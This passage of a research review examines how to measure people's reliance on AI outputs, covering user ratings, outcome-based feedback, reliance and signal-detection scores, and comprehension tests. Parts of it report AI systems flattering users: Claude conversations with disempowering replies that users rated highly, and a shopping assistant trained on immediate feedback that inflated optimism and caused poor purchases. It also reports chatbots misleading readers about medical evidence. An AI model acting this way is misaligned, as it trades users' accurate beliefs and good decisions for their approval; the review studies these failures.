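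The researchers used a version of Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a validation set, over 95% of Claude's classifications were within one level of a human rater's. The most common severe classification was for potential for false beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations.

The study measured approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. It compared the share of thumbs-ups in the conversations of concern with the share across the whole sample. It also looked for signs that the harm had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

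| What the conversation could affect | Thumbs-up share where the potential was moderate or severe | Thumbs-up share where there were signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Moral judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Personal decisions and actions | Above average | Well below average |

The last column suggests that users withdraw their approval when they notice a problem. Someone who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, whereas someone who has adopted a false belief usually does not. But part of this pattern may be due to how the researchers identified harm. They often recognised harmful actions by the user's expressions of regret, which are likely to come with a thumbs-down. Signs of a false belief included users thanking Claude or saying it had opened their eyes, which are likely to come with a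 thumbs-up.

The findings on potential harm avoid most of this circularity, but they are still associations. Users chose which conversations to rate, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so differences in topic are unlikely to explain it, but it may arise because people who seek reassurance rate chatbots more generously.

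A trained model does not necessarily favour the kinds of replies that users rated highly in the logs. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and selected among them with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Stronger selection did not substantially raise or lower the share of disempowering replies. The reward model therefore did not show the strong preference for them that the raw user ratings might suggest, but it did not correct the behaviour either. The prompts were artificial and the automated grader was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect.

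### Rating after the outcome is known

Developers could collect feedback later, once users have checked an answer or seen how the advice turned out. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. However, waiting only helps if users learn something in the meantime. In the Claude logs, most users who had acted on false beliefs still expressed those beliefs and expressed no regret. Return rates could also have the same bias as thumbs-up ratings, since Cheng and colleagues' participants expected to return to the agreeable adviser more often.

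Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested ratings given after people learn the outcome. They argue that someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to predict how the advice will turn out, and that the chatbot's own claims influence this prediction. A chatbot can therefore earn a higher rating by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic, but false optimism no longer helps once the user knows the outcome.

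The researchers trained two versions of a shopping assistant using feedback from another language model, which played the customers. That model evaluated one version at the end of the conversation. It evaluated the other after also receiving a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's needs.

Two hundred people then each tried one of the two versions. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and asked the assistant about products whose features they could not see. They decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction from one to five. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

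The researchers also scored each decision. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
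| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost the same before they learned the outcome, although one led to much worse purchases. For that assistant, immediate satisfaction was not significantly correlated with the decision score (p = .47). When people rated the assistants again after learning the outcome, their ratings reflected the difference in purchases.

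This is good evidence that outcome information makes ratings more useful, at least when the outcome is clear and immediate. It is weaker evidence about training on real users' delayed ratings, because a language model supplied both the training feedback and the outcomes. Liang and colleagues also did not test ratings given after users check an answer, since participants could not see the product details before deciding.

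People who bought nothing received no further information, so if an assistant had wrongly talked someone out of a suitable product, that person's second rating would not have reflected the mistake. This kind of feedback can expose overreliance but miss underreliance.

Judging by outcome can reward a lucky decision as well as fault a reasonable one. Suppose the company sends the termination letter with 60 days' notice and later discovers that nobody signed the amendment. The user may give the tool a thumbs-up, even though the file did not justify sending the letter. Over many contracts, some of these guesses would go wrong and lower the ratings, if users found out and traced the problem to the tool.

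## How is reliance scored?

Researchers score reliance by comparing people's decisions with an answer key that shows when the AI was right. If participants answered alone before seeing the AI's answer, researchers can also compare their first and final answers. Researchers combine this information in different ways, so one set of decisions can produce several "overreliance rates".

A hypothetical participant works through 100 yes-or-no questions. For each one, the participant answers alone, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer.

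| First answer | AI's answer | Cases | What the participant did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 35 | Kept the answer every time |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Kept the answer every time |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switched in 30, kept the answer in 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Switched in 12, kept the answer in 8 |

The participant gets 55 answers right alone and 73 after seeing the AI's answers, slightly fewer than the 75 they would get by always copying the AI.

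### Agreement, switching and error rates

The simplest score is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the AI's. Here it is 82 out of 100. But in 40 of those 82 cases, the participant had given the same answer before seeing the AI's, so the AI may not have influenced the final answer.

The switch rate covers only the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. It is the share of those cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, here 42 out of 60, or 70%. Neither rate uses the answer key, so the 12 harmful switches count the same as the 30 helpful ones.

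For numerical answers, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

Someone who first estimates 60, receives advice of 90 and settles on 80 has moved 20 of the 30 units towards the advice, which gives a weight of about 0.67. This score also doesn't depend on whether the advice was good.

Overreliance and underreliance rates do use the answer key. The simplest overreliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the participant gives as their final answer, here 17 of 25, or 68%. The simplest underreliance rate is the share of the AI's right answers that the participant finally rejects, here 10 of 75, or 13%.

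Raees and Papangelis's formulas divide by all the initial disagreements instead. This makes the participant's overreliance 12 out of 60, or 20%, and underreliance 10 out of 60, or 17%. Even if this participant had given in in all 20 disagreements where the AI was wrong, overreliance would have reached only 33%. A reader therefore can't compare overreliance rates from two papers without checking what each paper divides by.

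### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues propose two scores that treat good and bad advice separately:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong

The invented participant scores 30/40 = 0.75 on relative AI reliance and 8/20 = 0.40 on relative self-reliance. This means the participant usually takes good advice but also usually gives in to bad advice. A perfect participant would score 1 on both.

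Both scores leave out cases where the reviewer's first answer matched the AI's. This makes sense when the aim is to isolate the AI's influence, but it also removes the five cases where the reviewer and the AI were both wrong. Those mistakes would still harm an organisation that relies on the reviewer to catch them.

In an experiment with genuine and fake hotel reviews, Schemmer and colleagues showed about half of the 199 participants an explanation that highlighted the words behind the AI's classification. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% with the highlights and 29.6% without them (p = .05). Relative self-reliance was about the same in both groups (69.5% and 71.9%), and so were trust ratings (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7). The trust ratings therefore did not reflect that people with the highlights were taking more of the good advice.

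Participants without highlights switched to right advice in 29.6% of the relevant cases and to wrong advice in 28.1%. These similar rates suggest that they resisted wrong advice mainly because they seldom switched at all, whereas the researchers interpret the group's high self-reliance as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. With highlights, the rates were 38.9% and 30.6%, so the gap grew from about 1.5 to 8.3 percentage points. This is a modest improvement in telling good advice from bad, and participants' final accuracy was still not significantly higher than their accuracy without advice.

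These scores also need more cases than they may seem to. When the AI is right on eight reviews and wrong on eight, and participants' first answers are right about 55% of the time, each score is based on roughly four cases per person, so a single decision can move someone's score by 25 percentage points. Researchers can't fix the number of usable cases in advance, because it depends on participants' first answers.

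### Three views of the same decision

Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 experiments in their review by how the researchers define appropriate reliance. Ten take the "traditional" view, comparing only the final answer with the AI's. Another ten take the "appropriateness" view, using Schemmer and colleagues' scores. The other two take the "dominance" view, assessing whether the AI's influence on people helps or harms them. Researchers who take different views can classify the same decision quite differently.

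| First answer, AI's answer, final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

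Under the dominance view, a person who replaces a wrong answer with the AI's right one shows "beneficial over-reliance". Most other researchers would call this a success.

Of the 22 experiments in the review, 16 reported plain accuracy, the most common score, while 13 reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance. Some studies may therefore have failed to detect that a design stopped people from using good advice. Twenty experiments used participants without special expertise, and most of the tasks had a fixed right answer, so the scores are better established for laypeople doing classification tasks than for professionals reviewing a generated document.

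In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) scored more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies of medical diagnosis from sources including MRI scans, X-rays and electrocardiograms. Clinicians agreed with the AI in up to 81% of cases, but its influence on the quality of their decisions varied widely between the studies.

Clinicians in the MRI study had a "self-anchoring" score of 6.94. This score compares the odds that clinicians keep a wrong answer despite correct advice with the odds that they switch to the correct answer. A score this high means that they mostly kept their wrong answers when the AI was right. The agreement rate can still be high if clinicians and the AI usually reach the same answer independently.

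### Separating readiness to accept from discrimination

A person may accept a wrong output because they can't tell it is wrong or because they accept almost everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these causes.

The theory assumes that each output gives the user some impression of how sound it is. Right outputs tend to make a better impression than wrong ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The user accepts every output that makes an impression above some threshold. A lower threshold leads the user to accept more right outputs and more wrong ones. Discrimination is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong outputs, measured in standard deviations. Its usual symbol is d′, pronounced "d-prime":

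d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.85) is about 1.04 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. Someone who accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whatever that rate is.

Suppose a company tests two interfaces for the same AI system, which is right in 80 of 100 cases.

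| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 17 of 20 (85%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All outputs accepted | 93 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
| Cases handled correctly | 79 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| d′ | 0.61 | 1.56 |

A case counts as handled correctly if the user accepts a right output or rejects a wrong one. If the company looks only at acceptance, it will choose interface A. Users of interface B handle more cases correctly, but only three more, which could be due to chance in a small study. The difference in d′, which measures how well users tell right outputs from wrong ones, is large. Someone who accepted every output without looking would handle 80 cases correctly, slightly more than users of interface A do after spending time on review.

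The gap between the two acceptance rates, used earlier to compare users E and F, is easier to explain. It is 10 points for A and 55 for B. But the gap changes with the user's threshold for accepting outputs, even when their ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones stays the same. If B's users became readier to accept outputs and accepted 95% of right ones, with d′ unchanged at 1.56, they would also accept about 53% of wrong ones, and the gap would shrink to 42 points.

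The d′ calculation assumes that participants' impressions of right and wrong outputs follow normal curves with the same spread, which may not hold for a given task. It also fails when a participant accepts every right output or rejects every wrong one, because z is then infinite. Researchers can adjust the counts slightly to avoid this, but with only a few cases per person the adjustment strongly affects the result. A study that reports d′ should therefore also give the two acceptance rates, which show where users set their threshold.

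### How accuracy can rise without better judgment

If B's users lowered their threshold in this way, they would handle about 85 cases correctly instead of 82, but they would catch only nine of the 20 wrong outputs instead of 14. Because the AI is usually right, they would accept more additional right outputs than additional wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each error is, but the count of correct cases weights all errors equally.

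Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, work out this effect for users who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones at all. Let p be the AI's accuracy and a the share of outputs that the user accepts. The user accepts a share a of the right outputs and rejects a share 1 − a of the wrong ones, so the expected accuracy is:

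p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × a

When the AI is right more than half the time, 2p − 1 is positive, so accuracy rises steadily with acceptance. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, a user who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones reaches 42% accuracy by accepting 30% of outputs, 58% by accepting 70%, and 70% by accepting everything, without any improvement in judgment.

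The formula also gives a baseline for each interface. Someone who accepted 93% of outputs at random would handle about 76 cases correctly, only three fewer than users of A. Someone who accepted 74% at random would handle about 64 correctly, 18 fewer than users of B.

Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two explanations for an AI that is right 70% of the time. Without an explanation, users accept half the outputs at random and are 50% accurate. Both explanations raise accuracy to 60%. With one, users accept only 30% of outputs, all of them right. With the other, users accept 90% of outputs, and every output they reject is right, so they catch none of the AI's mistakes. The two explanations would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy.

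Rejecting too many outputs also lowers accuracy. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who rejects a quarter of its outputs must reject at least 15 right ones in every 100, since only ten are wrong. Even a reviewer who caught every mistake would then be 85% accurate, compared with 90% for the AI alone. These results are mathematical, so they hold for any yes-or-no task that fits the assumptions, but they do not show how often real interventions work this way.

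Some experiments report changes that look like a shift in threshold. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compares AI systems in different roles. A "Devil's Advocate" reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, whereas a "Recommender", which stated its recommendation directly, did the opposite. An "Analyzer" reduced both errors when the AI performed poorly. A change in threshold alone would normally lower one error and raise the other, so the Analyzer's result is better evidence that users judged individual outputs more accurately.

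An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people logical reasoning questions and found that those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little. A tutorial then showed participants their mistakes and explained the right answers. Reliance became more appropriate among people who had overestimated themselves, but less appropriate among those who had underestimated themselves. The researchers suspect that the tutorial gave the second group an exaggerated sense of being better than the AI.

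### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Someone who scores badly may be following the AI too often or in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) calculate how much each problem lowers the person's score. They define the reliance level as the share of cases in which the person follows the AI, counting only those where the person's own answer differs from the AI's. They compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information.

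Suppose a user and an AI tool disagree about the notice period in 100 contracts, and one of them is right each time. The tool is right in 45 of the 50 contracts without amendments and in five of the 50 with amendments. Someone who always follows the tool gets 50 right, as does someone who always follows the user. An ideal decision-maker follows the tool on contracts without amendments and the user on the others, and gets 90 right.

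The actual user follows the tool on 60 contracts, 40 without amendments and 20 with them. If the user's choices within each group are no better than random, we would expect 66 right answers. Guo and colleagues then ask how well the ideal decision-maker would do if forced to follow the tool in exactly 60 cases. The ideal decision-maker would follow it on all 50 contracts without amendments and on ten with them, which gives 82 right answers.

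| Decision-maker | Expected right answers |
|---|---|
| Always follows the same party | 50 |
| Actual user, who follows the tool 60 times | 66 |
| Ideal, but forced to follow the tool 60 times | 82 |
| Ideal, with a free choice | 90 |

Ideal use of the user's and the tool's answers could add 40 right answers to the baseline of 50, and the user gains 16 of them. The user loses eight, or 20% of the possible gain, by following the tool on ten too many contracts. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. The user loses the other 16, or 40%, by following the tool on the wrong contracts, which is called discrimination loss. A note that the tool often misreads amendments would help this user more than advice to trust it a little less, because that advice would address the smaller loss.

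Guo and colleagues applied their method to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI. Bansal and colleagues suggested that explanations had not improved results because they led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly, and that most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

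In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI together outperforming the AI alone. The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer brought people closer to the right overall level of reliance but did not help them recognise when the AI was wrong.

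The method considers both whether the user relied on the AI and how much that choice changed the expected result. If the user and the AI are about equally likely to be right, choosing the less reliable one lowers the expected result only slightly, so it has little effect on the score. An ordinary overreliance rate gives every such error the same weight. But the method allows only two choices, the user's answer or the AI's, so it cannot score a request for more information.

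### Agreement and recovery in the 2026 experiments

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of helping people review an AI's answers in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In one experiment, 100 students solved ten visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. In another, 80 students answered ten LSAT questions. The researchers chose items so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Participants saw the AI's answer alone or with further information, such as a written explanation or the probability that the AI assigned to each option. One group in the puzzle experiment worked without AI.

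The researchers measured agreement (the share of the AI's right answers that participants chose) and recovery (the share of its wrong answers that participants replaced with the right one).

| Task and information shown | Agreement | Recovery | Trust rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 3.95 |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 4.54 |
| LSAT, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | Not reported |
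| LSAT, AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 4.45 |
| LSAT, expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 3.80 |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 4.00 |

Agreement far exceeded recovery in every group. On the puzzles, people with written explanations recovered from fewer than one in six of the AI's mistakes, yet rated their trust at almost 4 out of 5. However, a participant who notices a problem and rejects the AI's wrong panel, but then picks another wrong one, doesn't count as recovering. People working without AI solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so low recovery may reflect difficulty in finding the right answer as well as excessive trust in the AI's. The figures also don't show what share of the AI's wrong answers participants accepted, which is needed to calculate d′.

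On the puzzles, the differences between types of support could be due to chance (p = .055 for recovery and p = .21 for agreement). The written explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI models. The LSAT results are clearer. People with AI-written explanations had the highest agreement and recovery, and answered 72.5% of questions correctly, significantly more than any other group. They were the only group to score higher than the AI, which got 60%. Because agreement and recovery rose together, a greater readiness to accept the AI's answers can't explain the improvement. Even so, these participants left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

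The ratings partly followed performance. On the LSAT questions, AI-written explanations received the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust, and they were also the most effective support, so the ratings would have led to the right choice. But the differences in trust were not significant in either experiment. People also rated the probabilities higher for trust than the expert explanations, but answered fewer questions correctly with the probabilities (47.0%) than with the expert explanations (55.5%).

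A smaller experiment separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Twenty-seven students solved puzzles alone, then could revise their answers after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing its explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence barely changed after the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. The explanations made the students more confident without improving their accuracy, though an experiment with so few participants could have missed a small improvement.

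### Judging by outcome or by available evidence

All these scores need an answer key, and the researcher has to decide what it records. An outcome key records whether an output was right or wrong according to the facts, including facts that emerged later. An evidence key records what a careful person could have concluded from the material at hand. This choice determines which decisions count as errors, so Fok and Weld's distinction between outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance matters in practice.

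In the contract case, if it later emerges that nobody signed the amendment, an outcome key scores the user who asked for the signature page first as underrelying, while an evidence key scores the request as correct whatever the missing page turns out to contain.

Guo and colleagues favour judging people by what they could expect beforehand, but this is hard to do. To know what an ideal decision-maker would expect, a researcher has to estimate how often the AI is right on cases of a given kind, and when every case is a different text, no two are exactly alike. Their main analysis therefore lets the ideal decision-maker know how each case turned out, which exaggerates how well a real person could have done. As a check, they grouped similar cases and estimated the AI's accuracy within each group, and they report that their conclusions held.

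People may also not make full use of the useful evidence on the screen. Cohen and colleagues tested a simple rule on the puzzle answers from the group that saw probabilities. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its top probability was well ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. It got 69.5% of the puzzles right, compared with 60.5% for the participants themselves. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment and tested it on the same data, so it might do less well on new puzzles. The result still suggests that participants could have made better use of the probabilities.

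An evidence key requires judgment about what users should notice. Anyone who opens the contract file can see that a page is missing, but only a lawyer may know that a clause is unenforceable. Researchers can reduce disagreement by writing the key before they collect data, using only the material participants will see. An outcome key is easier to agree on, and it records the errors that will actually harm an organisation.

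A study can use both keys by reporting separately how often people accept mistakes that the file reveals and mistakes that it does not. If people miss a mistake that the file reveals, a better display or more training may help. If the file does not reveal the mistake, reading it more carefully will not help, and the organisation needs a more accurate tool or more documents.

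## How is factual comprehension tested?

Researchers can test factual comprehension much as teachers test reading, by asking participants questions about a text they have read and marking the answers against a key. In a study of AI outputs, researchers must also decide what to ask about, because a user can understand what the output says, what its sources establish, or how the AI system behaves without understanding the other two.

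### What there is to understand

Suppose the tool in the contract example had misread the signed contract and reported a notice period of 30 days instead of 60. A researcher could then ask the user three questions.

| Subject | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The output | What notice period does the tool report? | 30 days |
| The sources | What notice period does the signed contract set? | 60 days |
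| The AI system | If an amendment changes the period, which period will the tool report? | The original one, if the tool tends to overlook amendments |

A user who answers "30 days" to the first question has understood the tool's report, but if the user then approves a letter giving 30 days' notice, the company will repeat the tool's mistake. Questions about the output alone therefore can't show calibrated reliance. They can still help explain a bad decision by showing whether the user misread the report and needs a clearer one, or understood and believed it and needs a reason to open the contract.

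Knowing what the sources establish is more useful, because a user who knows the contract sets 60 days can see the report is wrong. But people may misjudge sources too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions with and without an AI's help, and judged whether each source cited with the AI's answer supported that answer.

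| Physician's judgment of the cited sources | Correct advice adopted | Wrong advice resisted |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 77% | 35% |
| None supports the answer | 34% | 92% |

The two columns show relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, as Schemmer and colleagues define them. Physicians accepted 65% of the wrong advice when they saw support for it in the sources, compared with 8% when they saw none. Apparent support made them more likely to accept both correct and wrong advice. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 12 percentage points with apparent support and 26 without it.

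The physicians' agreement with an answer may also have influenced how they read its sources, so these figures don't prove that the citations changed their minds. The judgments also can't be scored for comprehension without an independent assessment of which sources support the answer.

### Writing and scoring the questions

Some comprehension questions test recall and others test inference. A reader can say what notice period the signed contract sets by finding one figure. The reader also has to apply that figure to say when the contract could end if the company gave notice on 1 March (the answer is 30 April). People can copy a figure without understanding its consequences, so recall questions alone may overstate comprehension. Wrong answers to inference questions are harder to interpret, because the participant may have understood the contract but miscounted the days.

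In a multiple-choice question, the wrong options should look plausible to someone who has read carelessly. For the notice period, 90 days is a good wrong option because it appears in the amendment. Anyone who picks it, as user B would, has probably confused the two documents. Ten years is a useless option because everybody can rule it out, which makes the right answer easier to guess.

With four options, someone who guesses blindly is right a quarter of the time. A standard correction removes the expected number of lucky guesses:

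corrected score = right answers − wrong answers / (options per question − 1)

Suppose a participant knows the answers to 8 of 20 four-option questions and guesses the other 12. On average, 3 guesses will be right and 9 wrong, for a total of 11 right answers. The correction subtracts 9/3 = 3, which recovers the 8. It assumes blind guessing, so the corrected score is too high for someone who can rule out two options and too low for someone who falls for a plausible wrong one.

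A select-all-that-apply question requires a separate decision on each option, so three options allow eight possible responses. A blind guess has a one-in-eight chance of earning credit if all three decisions must be right, and earns half the marks on average if each is scored separately. Someone who judges two of the three correctly scores zero under the first rule and two-thirds under the second, so a study needs to state which rule it uses. When a question may have no right option, a blank response could be either a correct answer or a skipped question, unless participants can select "none of these".

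Researchers also decide whether participants can look back at the text while answering. Scores partly reflect memory if they can't. Keeping the text available tests whether participants can find and interpret what they need, which is closer to the work of someone who approves a letter with the file open. It also makes it easier for online participants to paste the text and questions into a chatbot.

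A high score means little if people could have reached it without the output. Notice periods are often 30, 60 or 90 days, so someone who has never opened the contract file has a fair chance of guessing 60. To measure how much general knowledge and guessing contribute, researchers can give the same questions to a baseline group that has not seen the output. If readers of a summary average 75% and the baseline group averages 60%, the summary added only 15 percentage points. Researchers can also test draft questions on such a group and replace those that most people answer correctly. Changing the notice period in the file to 55 days would make the answer much harder to guess.

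### Summaries of medical research

*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of plain-language summary of Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on a medical question. Fifty people without medical training read three summaries written by experts. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot at least three questions about the abstract, and an AI model then wrote a summary tailored to their questions.

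The comprehension questions also came partly from an AI model, GPT-4o, which drafted ten select-all-that-apply questions for each review from the abstract and the expert's summary. Each question had three options, any number of which could be right, including none. The researchers requested five questions testing lower-level skills, such as recall, and five testing higher-level skills, such as analysis. But their instructions conflicted, because two questions had to test remembering, yet no question could be answerable by recalling a single sentence. The lower-level questions may therefore not be a clean test of recall.

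Three medical annotators then selected four of the ten questions. On ten reviews that all three worked through, their selections overlapped by 41%, measured as the number of questions in common divided by the number of different questions chosen. Two people who each picked four questions at random would overlap by about 27% on average. The 41% does not measure agreement on which answers are right. The annotators settled their differences by discussion and then divided up the other 109 reviews, so for most reviews one person decided which facts a reader ought to understand.

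Participants averaged 9.83 out of 12 on the test with the tailored AI summaries and 9.03 with the expert summaries (p = .009). Twenty-seven people did better with the AI summaries and 13 did worse. Participants also rated the AI summaries higher on all nine qualities they judged, including simplicity and faithfulness to the abstract. But people who gave higher ratings did not score higher on the test (no correlation exceeded .08 in size), so a favourable rating did not indicate that the person had understood the summary.

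The researchers had also given the AI the test questions, so its summaries may have scored higher because it wrote them for the test. The instructions required each AI summary to contain enough information to deduce every correct answer, and to avoid statements that would support a wrong one. The experts' summaries also contained the answers, because GPT-4o had drafted the questions to fit them, but the experts had not written with the questions in mind.

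The AI summaries were also shorter (285 words on average, against 398), and all participants read them after reading the expert summaries and discussing the research with a chatbot. Ten people got full marks with the AI summaries, so the test could not measure any further improvement in their comprehension. No group answered the questions without a summary, so the scores don't show how much participants learned from either version. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue Guo and colleagues in which readers understood human-written summaries better than AI-written ones, although they rated the two similarly.

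Conversations with the chatbot sometimes led people to wrong conclusions about the evidence. One participant asked about health programmes in childcare settings, and the chatbot described what such programmes often include. Although this participant may have understood the chatbot well, they chose answers that contradicted the review, which had found little or no effect on children's diet or physical activity.

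Chan and colleagues looked for further drawbacks by having five AI models write summaries with and without information about the reader. One of the models, GPT-5.2, then checked whether the abstract supported the claims that restated it, and whether passages from the medical literature supported any explanations the models had added. The table shows the scores GPT-5.2 gave its own summaries. A score of 1 means every claim had full support.

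| Information about the reader | Claims restating the abstract | Added explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| List of characteristics | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| The same information as a first-person story | 0.92 | 0.49 |

Tailoring therefore reduced support mostly for the added explanations. The automated check agreed with the majority of three medical annotators on 91% of 77 sampled claims. However, it compared each explanation with only five retrieved passages, so an explanation marked unsupported could still be true. Some tailored summaries also reinforced biases about protected groups. Qwen3-4B, a small model, did this most often, in 6.5% of its summaries based on first-person stories. That figure is less certain because the automated bias check matched the human majority on only 60% of sampled summaries.

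The 50 participants did not read any of these summaries, so the study does not show whether the added errors would have misled them. To find out, a researcher would need to give people the summaries that contain the errors and ask them what the original research found.

### Predicting the AI's decisions

Forward simulation means asking people to predict an AI system's decisions, as Buçinca and colleagues did with photographs of meals. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* to test how much people learn from partly wrong explanations.

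In one study, 200 people saw graphs of a wavy line that a simulated AI sorted into class A or class B. The class depended on one short stretch of the line, where a peak meant A and a valley meant B. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the explanation, a coloured highlight, to find the relevant stretch. The highlight did not reveal the class, and participants had to work out the rule.

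The researchers divided participants into four groups, which differed in how much of the highlight covered the correct stretch of the graph. Everyone made 20 practice predictions, learning the AI's decision after each, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. General knowledge did not help with such abstract graphs, and a guess had a 50% chance of being right. The correction for guessing in the table uses the formula given earlier.

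| Share of highlight in the right place | Test predictions correct | Corrected for guessing | Participants who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 38% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 25% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 9% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 5% | 2 of 48 |

People whose highlights were 70% or 55% correct did significantly worse than people whose highlights were all correct. The difference between the 85% and 100% groups could be due to chance, but the experiment could not rule out a substantial effect.

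Participants' scores were split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct highlights, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right, a score that guessing would produce less than 1% of the time. Many others stayed close to 50%. With highlights that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less accurate highlights mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, so in a group that averages 60%, hardly anyone may have scored near 60%.

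People who can predict an AI's decisions also cannot always explain them. Of the 23 good predictors, only 12 could state the rule. Nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words, and others may have found a way to use the highlight without understanding what the AI did. Researchers who want to know whether users could warn a colleague about an AI's weaknesses should therefore ask them to explain its behaviour as well as predict it.

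Participants also rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Across all groups, these ratings correlated only weakly with correct predictions (.24 at most). They were least informative when the explanations were faulty. The correlations ranged from .28 to .43 among people with fully correct highlights, but were mostly near zero in the other groups. Among people whose highlights were 55% correct, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than guesses.

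Every group received some explanation, so Baer and colleagues could not tell whether the poorer highlights drew people's attention away from the right stretch or gave them too little information. The simulated AI was also always right, and participants never had to decide whether to accept its answer. Forward simulation can support calibrated reliance if users learn where a system fails. A user who can predict that the contract tool will overlook amendments knows when to check its report. But another user may predict the same report because they believe amendments don't matter, and will approve the letter.

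### Medical questions put to a chatbot

Unlike participants who receive a finished summary, people who consult a chatbot about their health have to describe the problem to get the right information, and may leave out the detail that matters. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well 1,298 adults in the UK managed this. The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old.

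Participants read descriptions of everyday medical problems and imagined having them. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the three chatbots or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website. Participants then chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The conditions they named show whether those who chose the right action also knew what might be wrong.

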